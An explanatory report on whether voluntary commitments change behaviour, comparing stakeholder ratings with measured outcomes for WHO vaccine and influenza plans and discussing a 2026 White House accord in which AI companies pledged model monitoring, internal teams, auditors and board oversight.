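# Do voluntary commitments change behaviour? Stakeholder ratings and measured outcomes in global health plans and AI safety pledges

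## What is a voluntary global plan, and what would it mean for one to work?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to act, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Companies make such promises, alone or in groups, and so do governments. A global plan is a strategy with shared goals that an international body adopts. The body asks countries and organisations to carry out the plan but cannot force them to. Public health has relied on global plans for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the request of US presidents Joe Biden in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026.

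Evaluators often judge such promises with a stakeholder survey, a questionnaire for the people who run, fund, carry out or are affected by a plan. The answers show what those people think of the plan. Finding out whether it changed anyone's behaviour is a separate and much harder task.

### Soft law in health and in AI

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can make binding law but seldom does. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, can adopt treaties and, in a few fields, regulations that bind every member state that does not opt out. In 75 years, WHO has adopted only two major binding instruments: the International Health Regulations, on the spread of disease across borders, and a treaty on tobacco (Gostin, Meier and colleagues, 2024, *The World Health Organization was born as a normative agency*). The rest is what lawyers call soft law, which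 includes action plans, global strategies, codes of practice and declarations. Diplomats can agree on soft law faster than on a treaty, and governments accept it more readily because it does not bind them. If a plan is easy to sign because governments can ignore it without consequence, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that any of them intends to act.

Gostin and colleagues want WHO to use its lawmaking powers more. But they also report that governments neglected their obligations under the binding regulations during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that WHO's landmark achievement, the eradication of smallpox, came through cooperation without legal regulation. So we can't judge whether a plan will work from its lack of a penalty alone.

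For example, the Assembly adopted a global action plan for 2013–2020 on noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes. It was one of a series of plans and strategies from 2010 to 2015, on subjects from harmful drinking to malaria, that appear in *Global Strategies for the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases*. Nepal then prepared a national plan for 2014–2020. Nobody could have penalised Nepal for not writing one, but people involved still felt bound. "It's our obligation to implement and achieve the targets we had set," one of them said in *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation of a national multisectoral action plan*, a study of Nepalese stakeholders.

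The newest AI example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump and the executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official substitute for "artificial intelligence".) According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) by Baker Botts, another law firm.

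### From signature to outcome

A promise like this has to pass through several steps before it changes anything. After a chief executive signs it, the engineers who train the models have to learn what their employer promised. The company has to write the promise into its own rules, for example as a condition a model must meet before release, and pay for the team and the auditor. Then behaviour has to change, as when the team finds a fault and the company holds back a model it would otherwise have released. Only then can the result follow, which here would be fewer models breaking into computer systems. A health plan goes through the same steps, with a minister in place of the chief executive and district health offices in place of the engineers.

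Promises can fail at steps as basic as awareness. Hwang, Veira and colleagues (2020) found in *Global Vaccine Action Plan Lessons Learned II* that several country-level respondents did not know about the annual progress reports on the Global Vaccine Action Plan, the Assembly's immunisation strategy for 2011–2020.

Evaluators call a diagram of these steps a logic model. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, drew one for a scheme in England under which companies and other organisations signed pledges, from 2011, on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Their model implies that if signatories skip a step or do it badly, there is little or no chance of change at later steps, and the same applies to any plan. Losses also accumulate from step to step. Suppose 80% of the organisations that reach each of the five steps after signing (awareness,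 adoption into the organisation's rules, money and staff, changed behaviour, outcome) succeed at it. Only about a third of signatories would then reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Evaluators call the middle of this chain outputs and the end outcomes. An output is something people produce under a plan, such as a national strategy, a report or a published policy. An outcome is a measured change in behaviour or in the world, such as vaccination coverage, smoking or a company's release decisions. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) adds that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work. That makes them convenient evidence of progress, because the people in charge can be sure of delivering them. The glossary defines outcomes more narrowly, as the effects of a plan's outputs, so calling a rise in coverage an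 "outcome" of a plan in that sense already claims that the plan caused it. The wider sense is safer because it leaves the cause open.

The accord shows the difference. Its signatories have since agreed dates with the White House, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. An outsider could check each of these items, which is a merit, but they are all outputs. A company could deliver them all on time and still release the same models it would have released anyway.

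### Why a signatory might keep its word

Reputation is the most obvious force. Knai and colleagues found that organisations' main reasons for joining the English scheme included corporate social responsibility, a better public image and, to a lesser extent, the hope of staving off regulation. But a broken promise can hurt a reputation only if outsiders can see the breach. Shared targets define what counts as falling short, and public reporting shows who has done so. The Paris Agreement on climate change depends heavily on both. Governments choose their own pledges, a collective review follows every five years, and campaigners name and shame those that fall short, as Berliner, Higham and Setzer (2023) describe. Money can also encourage governments to follow a plan when donors or finance ministries pay for what it recommends, although respondents disagreed about whether the vaccine plan had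 brought in any money.

The threat of a law can also affect whether companies keep their promises. The accord leaves open that legislating its steps may make sense "over time", and Congress is considering a bill with many of the same principles. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. A company that expects a law if the promises fail has a reason to keep them. But if it signs to avoid a law, it gets what it wanted on the day it signs, and the threat then depends on how ready legislators are to return to the subject.

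Berliner and colleagues also argue that unenforced promises can help indirectly. They draw on the Open Government Partnership, whose members include 75 national governments. Members write reform plans every two years, and an independent mechanism reviews them. Governments leave many of these commitments unfulfilled, but Berliner and colleagues credit the repeated cycle with spreading new norms and model policies, giving reformers regular deadlines for pressing governments to act, and building coalitions. If they are right, a plan can do some good even where compliance is poor. They predict similar effects from the Paris reviews, but concede that climate action cannot wait for several five-year rounds.

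The reasons to expect little from voluntary commitments are more practical. Some are worded too loosely for anyone to break. Signatories in England undertook to "foster a culture of responsible drinking", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a brewer had failed to do so, though the individual pledges underneath were more specific and came with delivery plans. Even when the wording is precise, breaking a commitment may have no consequences. Panjwani and Caraher, in a passage that appears in *How commerce influences health and oral health*, called the English approach "fundamentally flawed" for expecting companies to put public health above their own interests.

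Signatories can also promise what they already do. An interviewee in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors* recalled a very large food retailer that announced commitments to reduce salt, sugar and fats when it had already met its targets. This is one person's recollection, but all signatories have the same incentive, since a pledge to carry on as before is the easiest kind to make. Knai and colleagues found English businesses making membership easier in this way. Part of the accord may have the same problem, because many AI developers had internal safety teams before they were asked to promise one.

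This last problem is probably the worst for an evaluator, because a company that pledges what it already does will truthfully report full compliance. An evaluator can spot a vague pledge by reading it, and a journalist may uncover a broken one.

### Four questions about one plan

In an invented example, a five-year plan aims to raise vaccination coverage, the share of children who receive a given vaccine, from 80% to 90% in a region of ten countries. Eight of the ten governments publish the national strategy that the plan recommends. After five years, coverage is 84%. In a survey, the people involved rate the plan's contribution at 2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. But coverage had already been rising for years before the plan, at a pace that would have brought it to 83% without the plan.

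| Question | What answers it | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Did the people involved like the plan? | Stakeholder survey | Fairly well: 2 out of 3 |
| Did countries carry it out? | Outputs | Mostly: 8 of 10 wrote a strategy |
| Did the region meet the target? | Outcome against target | No: 84% against 90% |
| Did the plan cause the change? | Outcome against what would have happened anyway | A little: 84% against 83% |

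The 80% is the baseline, the level before the plan began. The 83% is the counterfactual, the level that would have been reached without the plan. Attribution means establishing how much of an observed change the plan caused, which here is 84 − 83 = 1 percentage point. Subtracting the baseline instead (84 − 80 = 4) would also credit the plan with a rise that was already under way. If the region has five million births a year, one point still means 50,000 more vaccinated children in each year's births.

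The last two answers can be opposite if we change the invented history. Suppose that, without the plan, a war in the region would have driven coverage down to 75%. The same 84% now reflects an effect of nine percentage points, so the plan was a great success even though it missed its target. Or suppose that the drafters had set the target at 82%. The region beats it, but would have done so without a plan.

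Evaluators can observe the other figures, but they have to estimate the 83%. They may extend the earlier trend and test whether later data depart from it (an interrupted time series), or compare the change among those who signed with the change among those who did not (difference-in-differences). If the estimate could be off by two percentage points in either direction, the plan's effect could be anywhere from minus one to plus three points, and evaluators can't tell whether it had any effect. If Berliner and colleagues are right about norms, the comparison with non-signatories can also understate the plan's effect, because the gap narrows when countries outside the plan copy those inside it.

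Additionality applies the same reasoning to a single pledge. It is the part of the signatory's action that would not have happened without the pledge. Under the OECD/IsDB definition, an action can be additional because it is larger, better, quicker, in another place or for other people, or because it happens at all. If a pledge leads a company to hire an external auditor in 2026 instead of 2028, it has added only two years of audits.

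Attribution does not require the plan to be the only cause. A looser term, contribution, describes the part a plan plays alongside other efforts. A claim of contribution is easier to defend but less informative. In the example, the plan's effect is one point, but the claim would still be true if the effect were a tenth of a point.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that reflects well on oneself or one's colleagues, can distort the survey score, because the people who know a plan well enough to rate it have often spent years working on it. Hwang and colleagues list this bias among the limits of their own surveys. Even candid raters could misjudge a plan's effect. An immunisation manager who worked hard on the invented plan would have seen coverage rise by four points, but she could not have seen the 83% in her daily work.

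## How did stakeholders rate the Global Vaccine Action Plan, and were its targets met?

The Global Vaccine Action Plan, which ran from 2011 to 2020, resembled the invented plan above and had the same target of 90% coverage. Researchers asked several hundred people what they thought of it. WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated every year how many infants had received their vaccines, so we can compare the ratings with results.

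### Familiar goals and a new yearly review

Five organisations led the drafting of the plan: WHO, UNICEF, the vaccine funder Gavi, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. MacDonald, Mohsni and colleagues (2020) report in *Global vaccine action plan lessons learned I* that people from more than 140 countries and 290 organisations took part. Health ministers endorsed the plan unanimously at the World Health Assembly in 2012.

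The Global Vaccine Action Plan had five goals: a world free of polio; the elimination of measles, rubella and neonatal tetanus (tetanus in newborns) from specified regions and countries; high vaccination coverage everywhere; new vaccines and technologies; and fewer deaths among young children. Six strategic objectives covered the conditions for meeting these goals, such as political will, public demand for vaccines, fair access and research.

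Governments had already made most of these promises, so it is hard to say what the plan added. They had undertaken to eradicate polio and eliminate measles, and the goal on child deaths built on one of the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals. The previous strategy, for 2006–2015, had encouraged the introduction of new vaccines and set countries a 90% coverage target, which Brown, Burton and colleagues (2011) reviewed in *A mid-term assessment of progress towards the immunization coverage goal*. Many people had expected the plan to bring extra money, but it brought none.

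The yearly review was an innovation. A working group of WHO's Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE) compared the latest figures with the targets and recommended corrections. SAGE sent the report through WHO's Executive Board to the Assembly, where ministers discussed it every year until 2018. Regional expert groups began similar reviews in the second half of the decade.

According to *Global Vaccine Action Plan lessons learned III* (Cherian, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), WHO and its partners met national delegations during the Assembly to press for action after a bad report. Nobody at the global level had any other mechanism for holding a government to the plan.

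### Five rounds of questions

Hwang and colleagues combined three surveys and two series of interviews that evaluators ran between 2017 and 2019. The table groups the replies by whether respondents spoke from a global, regional or country perspective.

| Study | Date | Replies | Global / regional / country | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interviews | May–June 2017 | 40 | 28 / 11 / 1 | 69% |
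| Survey 1 | 2017–2018 | 96 | 38 / 6 / 52 | Up to 43%, then 87% in a second phase |
| Survey 2 | June 2018 | 158 | 85 / 24 / 49 | 62% |
| Survey 3 | February–April 2019 | 56 | 30 / 12 / 14 | 49% |
| Second interviews | March–May 2019 | 40 | 18 / 8 / 14 | 67% |

Only some of these studies were about the plan's effect. Survey 3 and the second interviews, which WHO commissioned from Hwang and colleagues, dealt directly with what the plan had contributed. The first interviews dealt largely with how the plan had come about and how to write the next one, and Survey 2 covered what people at a meeting in Rwanda thought a new strategy should contain.

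In the second phase of Survey 1, the only independent study, the researchers approached immunisation managers and WHO and UNICEF staff in 20 populous countries where coverage had risen or fallen by at least 5% from 2010 to 2016. Comparing opinions in improving countries with those in declining countries would have helped link ratings to outcomes, but Hwang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

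Survey 3 covered 36 actions connected with the plan, such as the regional progress reports. Of the 115 people asked to score each action's contribution to improving immunisation worldwide, 56 replied. The scale ran from 0 ("no contribution") through 1 ("slight") and 2 ("moderate") to 3 ("important"), and the actions' average scores ranged from 1.4 to 2.3. Respondents also scored the plan's contribution to each of its six strategic objectives, with averages from 1.3 to 2.0. The highest went to the visibility of immunisation, political will and equity. People with regional or national roles gave scores similar to or slightly higher than those from people with global roles.

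The typical respondent thought the plan had helped moderately. MacDonald and colleagues warn that campaigns against single diseases can draw money and attention away from general health programmes, but respondents who thought the plan had done this could not give it a negative score.

The 59 people who did not reply could also have changed the averages. If each of them had given a 1 to an action with the top average of 2.3, its average would have dropped to about 1.6. Hwang and colleagues found no clear difference in response rates between global, regional and country stakeholders, but people who had little to do with the plan presumably had the least reason to reply.

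Interviewees were more critical. Many praised the plan for giving the field a common agenda and language, and thought it better known than the previous strategy. But they also saw it as "top-down", because a handful of organisations had written the final text after wide consultation. Some said that national governments had not taken responsibility for it. On its broader effect, interviewees gave a weaker endorsement than "moderate contribution", as most could not attribute the decade's progress to the plan, which reinforced existing programmes and ran alongside many others.

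### What the world achieved by 2020

Hwang and colleagues expected the world to miss four of the five goals. The table below compares the main targets, as Cherian and colleagues list them, with results from MacDonald and colleagues and from *The World of Immunization* (Lindstrand, Cherian and colleagues, 2021). Coverage here means DTP3 coverage, the share of infants who receive all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Health agencies use it as a marker of how well immunisation services work overall because they can compare it over time and between countries.

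| Goal | Main targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | No spread of wild virus by 2014; certified eradication by 2018 | Two of three virus types eradicated; the third still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan, with 140 cases in 2020 |
| Elimination | Neonatal tetanus by 2015; measles and rubella each in five of six WHO regions by 2020 | Tetanus: 28 of 40 priority countries by July 2019. Measles: no region. Rubella: the Americas |
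| Coverage | Every country at 90%, and every district at 80%, by 2015 for DTP3 | About 86% worldwide, flat from 2010 to 2018; about a third of countries met the district target |
| New vaccines | A vaccine against a major disease that had none; at least one new vaccine introduced in all 139 low- and middle-income countries by 2020 | New vaccines in use, including one for dengue; 116 countries had introduced a vaccine by 2017 |
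| Child deaths | Under-five mortality two-thirds below its 1990 level by 2015, and lower still by 2020 | Down from 93 to 39 deaths per 1,000 births between 1990 and 2018, a fall of 58% |

MacDonald and colleagues describe the target on child deaths as "very close to being achieved", which seems too generous. They list 42 deaths per 1,000 beside the target year of 2015, but the target was a two-thirds cut from 93, or 31. The rate was still 39 in 2018.

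They also expected the world to narrowly miss the target on introducing new vaccines. A year later, Lindstrand and colleagues called it the only target the world had met. They gave no final count of countries, so this part of the fourth goal is best read as met or nearly met.

The measles result was the worst. Outbreaks stop only when about 95% of children are immune through vaccination. In 2018, about 86% of children worldwide received a first dose and 69% a second. The Americas, the only region to have verified elimination, lost that status in 2018. Reported cases worldwide rose from 170,000 in 2017 to 863,000 in 2019.

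Some of the targets were probably out of reach when ministers adopted them. Brown and colleagues had calculated from the 2005–2010 trend that 45 of 194 countries and territories would not reach 90% coverage by 2015. The planners nevertheless set 2015 as the deadline for every country to reach 90%, and added the target for every district. The failure to meet the coverage target was therefore predictable before the Assembly voted.

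War, political instability, migration and a growing reluctance to accept vaccines made the targets harder to meet during the decade. Governments in low- and middle-income countries that reported data raised their spending on immunisation by about a third, but spending fell in a dozen countries, and total funding fell short of what the targets required. The African region set lower targets than the global ones. Some governments and organisations pursued only the goals that suited their own priorities.

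### Did coverage rise because of the plan?

Coverage did not rise, so the question is whether it would have fallen without the plan. Brown and colleagues put it at 74% in 2000, 79% in 2005 and 85% in 2010. After that it stayed where it was. (Lindstrand and colleagues date the plateau from 2000, but the earlier rise in Brown and colleagues' figures is too large to ignore.)

The trend before the plan is a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Coverage rose 11 points in the ten years before the plan, and extending that line gives about 95% in 2019, compared with an actual 85%. A simple interrupted time series would therefore suggest, implausibly, that the plan did great harm. Part of the earlier rise came from Eastern Asia, where coverage rose from 87% in 2005 to 99% in 2010 and could rise little further. Many of the countries with persistently low coverage had conflict and weak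 health systems, so further gains were bound to be harder.

Because of population growth, health workers also had to vaccinate about 5 million more infants in 2018 than in 2010 to keep coverage level. In Africa, where the number of births was rising, governments had to expand their programmes substantially to do this. If the plan helped them, it was worth having even though coverage did not rise. But coverage would look just as flat if the plan had made no difference and services had grown for other reasons.

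The other standard method, difference-in-differences, needs a comparison group that did not endorse the plan. Every government at the Assembly had endorsed it, so no such group existed.

Gavi pays for new vaccines in poorer countries but not in richer ones, which allows a partial comparison of the effects of funding and endorsement. Lindstrand and colleagues report that middle-income countries without Gavi's support introduced new vaccines more slowly than the countries it supported. Coverage with vaccines against pneumococcus and rotavirus, which cause pneumonia and diarrhoea, became higher in Gavi-supported countries than the world average. Both groups had endorsed the plan, so this suggests that funding mattered more for new vaccines than endorsement did. But the comparison does not fully separate the two, since Gavi helped to lead the plan and might have raised less money without it.

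WHO and UNICEF estimate coverage by combining government reports with household surveys, using judgement where the two disagree. Brown and colleagues note that the agencies publish no margin of error with these estimates. A change of a percentage point or two could be an error in the data. The estimates are still far better evidence than opinions of whether coverage rose, though they cannot show why.

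### Where ratings and results came apart

Research went better than most of the plan. During the decade, health workers began to use new vaccines against dengue and meningitis B, three African countries started pilot programmes with a malaria vaccine, and an Ebola vaccine helped in outbreaks. Yet most respondents to Survey 3 thought that the plan had contributed little or nothing to its research objective, which suggests that they did not simply give high marks to whatever had gone well. Several interviewees said that existing research programmes would have delivered the progress anyway. Two stakeholders disagreed and credited the plan with engaging pharmaceutical companies.

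This speaks well for the respondents. They were asking themselves what would have happened without the plan, which is the right question.

Equity was among the three objectives for which respondents gave the plan the most credit, yet only about a third of countries had reached 80% coverage in every district, the plan's own measure of fair access. Respondents may have been thinking of attention rather than coverage. In the interviews, people credited the yearly reviews with drawing attention to differences between districts, which a plan can do even if coverage does not change. The other two highly rated objectives, visibility and political will, are also matters of attention, and outsiders can't easily check either.

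The clearest mismatch is over monitoring. Six of the seven monitoring questions in Survey 3 averaged between 2 and 3, and no action scored above 2.3, so all six must have been close to 2. A majority of respondents thought monitoring had made a moderate or important contribution to accountability, but interviewees generally called accountability poor. One complained that the plan's governance had "no teeth", and another thought little would change without a "financing whip". Some were unsure who was supposed to be accountable to whom.

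Differences between the two groups do not explain much of this, because 70% of those in the second interviews had also received Survey 3. The difference in the questions probably does. People scored separate activities in the survey, with little room to complain, but talked about the outcome in the interviews. Suppose the plan's yearly reports had raised accountability for vaccination from 1 to 2 out of 10. A respondent could then truthfully call the reports an important contribution and accountability poor. Both statements are useful, but a health minister who hears only the first may think the problem is solved.

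Hwang and colleagues also defend the ratings on the grounds that many activities can contribute to an improvement without achieving the desired change. A rating can therefore be right about a contribution even when countries miss the target. The argument is sound, and the hypothetical plan that kept coverage up during a war is an example.

However, the same argument could be used to defend a score of 2 whether coverage had been 95%, 86% or 75%, because one can always imagine that it would have been lower without the plan. Checking whether the respondents were right requires an independent estimate of what coverage would have been without the plan, and none of these studies made one. Hwang and colleagues accept that crediting the plan with benefits is "highly subjective and difficult to validate".

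### The evaluators' own doubts

Hwang and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They relied on opinions because there were no objective data on the plan's value. The respondents came from a "highly interconnected" community of experts, which makes social desirability bias a particular concern. Each respondent knew mainly their own field, while the plan covered everything from polio to research funding. The researchers worked mostly in English and did not check any of the respondents' statements against other evidence.

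Some people also took part in more than one study. At least 12 of those in the second series of interviews had been in the first, so the two series of 40 interviews each represent at most 68 people. Hwang and colleagues present the similar results of the five studies as broad consensus, and the results show that people did not change their minds. But this agreement is weak evidence that their views are correct, because the studies asked some of the same people twice.

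Six of the nine evaluators declared a past or current role in the plan. Noni MacDonald chaired the SAGE working group that wrote the yearly assessments. Christoph Steffen managed the secretariat for monitoring, and Angela Hwang and Thomas Cherian had served on it. People who had run the monitoring therefore asked others in the field how good it was, and received favourable answers. The same nine people declared no competing interests in their separate paper on monitoring.

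Their involvement is more likely to have affected the answers they received than their reporting. They knew the plan better than any outsider could have, and they reported that the monitoring had failed to hold governments and agencies accountable, which is a damaging thing to say about one's own work. But a manager who receives a questionnaire from former colleagues at WHO and the Gates Foundation has some reason to be polite. The next section discusses how large such effects usually are.

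In principle, a study could have compared vaccination coverage before and after in countries whose governments aligned their national plans with the regional ones and took the lead, and in countries whose governments did not. The governments that aligned were probably keener on vaccination to begin with, which would make the plan look more effective than it was, but the comparison would still have been a start. Cherian and colleagues say they did not try to gather empirical evidence of what the monitoring had changed in countries. They also had no information on how individual countries monitored their own progress.

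### Immunization Agenda 2030

WHO's member states endorsed a successor, the Immunization Agenda 2030, in August 2020. In response to the complaint about top-down drafting, the new plan drew on input from more than 60 organisations and workshops for over 750 people. It makes "country-owned" one of four core principles and puts immunisation within general primary health care, where the earlier plan leaned towards separate campaigns against particular diseases.

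They also meant to change the monitoring. Interviewees had asked for fewer indicators and for checks on whether anyone carried out the yearly recommendations. Some had also thought the yearly discussion at the Assembly too narrow a channel for reaching countries. SAGE advised stronger national and subnational monitoring to promote accountability. Cherian and colleagues suggested giving the job to independent national bodies, such as the expert committees that advise governments on vaccines. WHO then developed the new framework in consultation with countries. There is now a separate global target for zero-dose children, those who receive no vaccine in their first year. A government can act on the number of these children more easily than on an average, because it counts particular children whom health services have missed.

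So far, outcomes under the new plan look similar to those under the old one. Worldwide, 85% of infants received all three doses of the DTP vaccine in 2025 and 90% received at least one, according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). Both figures were a point higher than a year earlier but a point lower than in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO and UNICEF revise their whole series every year, so this 85% cannot be reliably compared with the 86% that MacDonald and colleagues reported for 2018. UNICEF's statement that coverage has stayed within the same narrow range since 2009 is better evidence, because it comes from a single edition of the data. That period covers all of the old plan and half of the new one.

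About 13.5 million children were zero-dose in 2025, nearly 750,000 fewer than in 2024. UNICEF still considers the world further off track for its target, presumably because the target requires a faster decline. Measles vaccine coverage was 84% for the first dose and 77% for the second, and 57 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks. More than half of the zero-dose children lived in places affected by conflict or instability, where events can outweigh any effect of a global plan. In Sudan, the share of infants receiving a first DTP dose rose by 35 percentage points in one year, while in Syria it fell by 6.

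As under the earlier plan, countries with outside funding report better results. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports that the countries Gavi supports vaccinated a record 73 million children in 2025. That count can rise with the number of births, and Gavi was seeking further investment when it reported the figure. Most zero-dose children also live in countries that Gavi supports. Down To Earth's *Africa remains off-track in the fight against vaccine-preventable diseases, says WHO report* describes an April 2026 analysis by WHO and Gavi, which found that the African region is off track for the 2030 targets and that progress has slowed in recent years.

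The formal assessment of Immunization Agenda 2030 so far is its Mid-Term Review. WHO's *SAGE Greenbook Sept2025* (2025) lists the findings for discussion by SAGE in September 2025, before they went to the World Health Assembly. At the Assembly in May 2026, more than 70 member states and regional groups strongly supported the review and repeatedly warned that progress was off track, according to WHO's *Global health leaders reaffirm commitment to Immunization Agenda 2030* (2026). The pattern was similar in 2019, when the Global Vaccine Action Plan received praise but performed poorly against its targets.

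An interviewee in TechNet-21's *Q&A* on the review argues that challenging targets push people further than they would otherwise have gone, which could justify high targets even when countries miss them. The coverage record can't show whether this is true, because it doesn't show what countries would have achieved with easier targets.

Data for testing such claims are also becoming scarcer. Governments submitted 18 national immunisation surveys for the latest estimates, compared with 50 the year before and an average of 33 a year from 2015 to 2019. These surveys are the main check on the figures governments report about themselves.

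## How far can the ratings of people involved in a plan be trusted?

Hwang and colleagues had no independent figures for checking their respondents' opinions of the vaccine plan. Another WHO plan, the Global Action Plan for Influenza Vaccines, which ran from 2006 to 2016, allows a closer check. Much of what it aimed to change can be measured, such as the number of doses the world's factories could make. WHO had been collecting those figures for years when it asked people in the field how much progress they saw.

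### Seventy-seven replies

After an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2005, health officials recognised that the world would run short of vaccine in an influenza pandemic and that a few rich countries made most of the supply. A WHO consultation endorsed the Global Action Plan for Influenza in 2006. Nannei, Goldin and colleagues (2016), in *Stakeholders’ perceptions of 10 years of the Global Action Plan for Influenza*, list its three objectives, which are wider use of seasonal vaccine (the kind people receive every year), more capacity to make pandemic vaccine, and vaccines that are quicker to make, have higher yields and give broader and longer protection. The first two objectives are linked because factories that make seasonal vaccine would switch to pandemic vaccine in an emergency.

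The goal was to make enough vaccine to give 70% of the world's population two doses within six months of manufacturers receiving the virus strain.

WHO put its questionnaire online, in English only, from December 2015 to February 2016. It wrote to people who had attended the plan's two consultations, to industry associations and to its own immunisation advisers, and advertised on websites and in newsletters. Seventy-seven people from 28 countries replied, and 58% of them worked on the supply side, in manufacturing, research or biotechnology. More than half came from high-income countries and 4%, or about three people, came from Africa. Eleven of the 14 manufacturers that the plan had funded to start making influenza vaccine took part.

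Of the 74 people who answered the question about the goal, 84% thought it was still relevant, one disagreed and the rest gave no opinion. Respondents then rated global progress on each objective as very good, good, poor or very poor. Progress on vaccine use was rated poor by 12.5%, and the same share rated progress on production capacity poor. For progress towards better vaccines, 33% chose poor and one person chose very poor.

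### The ratings beside the figures

WHO estimates capacity by asking manufacturers how many doses they could make in a year at full scale. *The 2015 global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccine* (McLean, Goldin and colleagues, 2016) gives the figures below for 2006 and 2015, and *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023* (Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives those for 2023. The best long series on vaccine use is the number of doses distributed, which IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, collects from manufacturers.

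| Objective | Called progress poor | Early figure | Later in the plan | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal vaccine use (doses distributed) | 12.5% | 262 million (2004) | About 490 million (2011) | 679 million |
| Capacity, seasonal vaccine (doses a year) | 12.5% for capacity as a whole | 500 million (2006) | 1.47 billion (2015) | 1.53 billion |
| Capacity, pandemic vaccine (doses a year, best case) | As above | 1.5 billion (2006) | 6.37 billion (2015) | 8.26 billion |
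| Better vaccines | 33% | No simple count | No simple count | No simple count |

The mild ratings for production capacity don't show how far the plan fell short of its goal. Seasonal capacity almost tripled in nine years, and pandemic capacity more than quadrupled. But the goal required about 10.4 billion doses in six months, and McLean and colleagues estimated 6.37 billion in twelve. At a steady pace, the factories would have made about 3.2 billion doses in six months, less than a third of the goal. A respondent could reasonably call this either good progress or a failure. WHO had asked about progress, so the ratings don't contradict the figures.

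Seasonal capacity had already reached 1.42 billion doses by 2011, peaked at about 1.5 billion in 2013 and then slipped. People who answered in early 2016 were therefore looking back on several flat years after a quick rise, which a single rating for the whole decade can't show. Respondents from manufacturers, who presumably knew the factories best, were more negative about this objective than other respondents.

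Estimated pandemic vaccine capacity kept rising after 2011 mainly because of how WHO calculates it, rather than because of new factories. A pandemic dose needs only one strain, so WHO multiplies a factory's seasonal capacity by the number of strains in its seasonal vaccine. When a manufacturer moves from the traditional three-strain vaccine to a four-strain one, the estimate rises by a third although the factory makes no more seasonal doses. Some companies can also add an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response so that each dose needs less active material. Two multinationals with approved adjuvants accounted for close to 2 billion of the 6.37 billion doses. In September 2023, WHO recommended leaving the fourth strain out of seasonal vaccines, which removes one source of this growth.

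The ratings and the figures differ more on vaccine use. In *Seasonal influenza vaccine dose distribution in 157 countries (2004–2011)*, Palache, Oriol-Mathieu and colleagues (2014) found that distribution rose by about 87% from 2004 to 2011, but by only 12% from 2008 to 2011. McLean and colleagues also describe seasonal demand as having plateaued. Distribution later peaked at 814 million doses in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and IFPMA reports that it had fallen 17% by 2023.

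When WHO asked respondents to name the plan's shortcomings in their own words, one of the most common answers was that it had not greatly increased demand for seasonal vaccine. Yet only one in eight had rated progress on vaccine use as poor. Similarly, the vaccine plan's respondents scored its monitoring well and then complained about accountability in interviews. In both cases the comments were closer to the evidence than the scores were.

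The ratings were most accurate about better vaccines, the objective that respondents ranked last. Several commented that there had been no breakthrough. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* (Sparrow, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports that 22 new influenza vaccine technologies had reached clinical trials by April 2020, but in 2026 WHO was still writing about what next-generation vaccines could achieve. Respondents from manufacturers had been much more positive than the rest, whose ratings look closer to the truth ten years later. The manufacturers' respondents may have known more about vaccines in development, or they may have judged their own work more kindly.

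### Records have errors too

The capacity figures also come from manufacturers' answers to a questionnaire. Thirty-five of 44 manufacturers replied in 2015. For 2019, 18 of the 36 approached completed the survey, and for 2023 WHO got updated information on 20 of 32. It filled most of the gaps for 2023 with the 2019 answers, so the apparent stability since 2019 is partly due to reused data.

In 2015, some manufacturers assumed an unlimited supply of eggs, in which most influenza vaccine is grown, while others counted only the eggs they expected to get. The best case also assumes that a pandemic strain would need no more active material per dose than a seasonal one. If it needed twice as much, the 2023 figure would be 4.13 billion doses instead of 8.26 billion.

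Counts of vaccine use also differ. Governments reported distributing over 525 million doses in 2023 (Meslé, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *Influenza vaccine recommendations and coverage (2018–2023)*), while the industry's figure was 679 million. Only 106 countries and territories reported a number of doses, which probably explains much of the difference.

These errors are large, but they are easier to deal with than errors in ratings. A dose means the same thing to everyone who counts it, and the assumptions are written down, so another researcher can change one and recalculate, which isn't possible with a rating of "good".

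### How far self-reports can be from the truth

Medical researchers have measured the gap between self-reports and records more directly. *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment* is a study of people with diabetic foot ulcers who were treated with a removable device that takes pressure off the foot. On average, patients overstated how much they used the device by 43 percentage points, and individual errors ranged from almost nothing to about 90 points. When the researchers asked some of the patients again at a second visit, their answers agreed poorly with their earlier ones.

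The correlation between reported and measured use was 0.46, so the reports accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in measured use between patients (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The reports were far too high overall, and they were also a weak guide to which patients used the device most.

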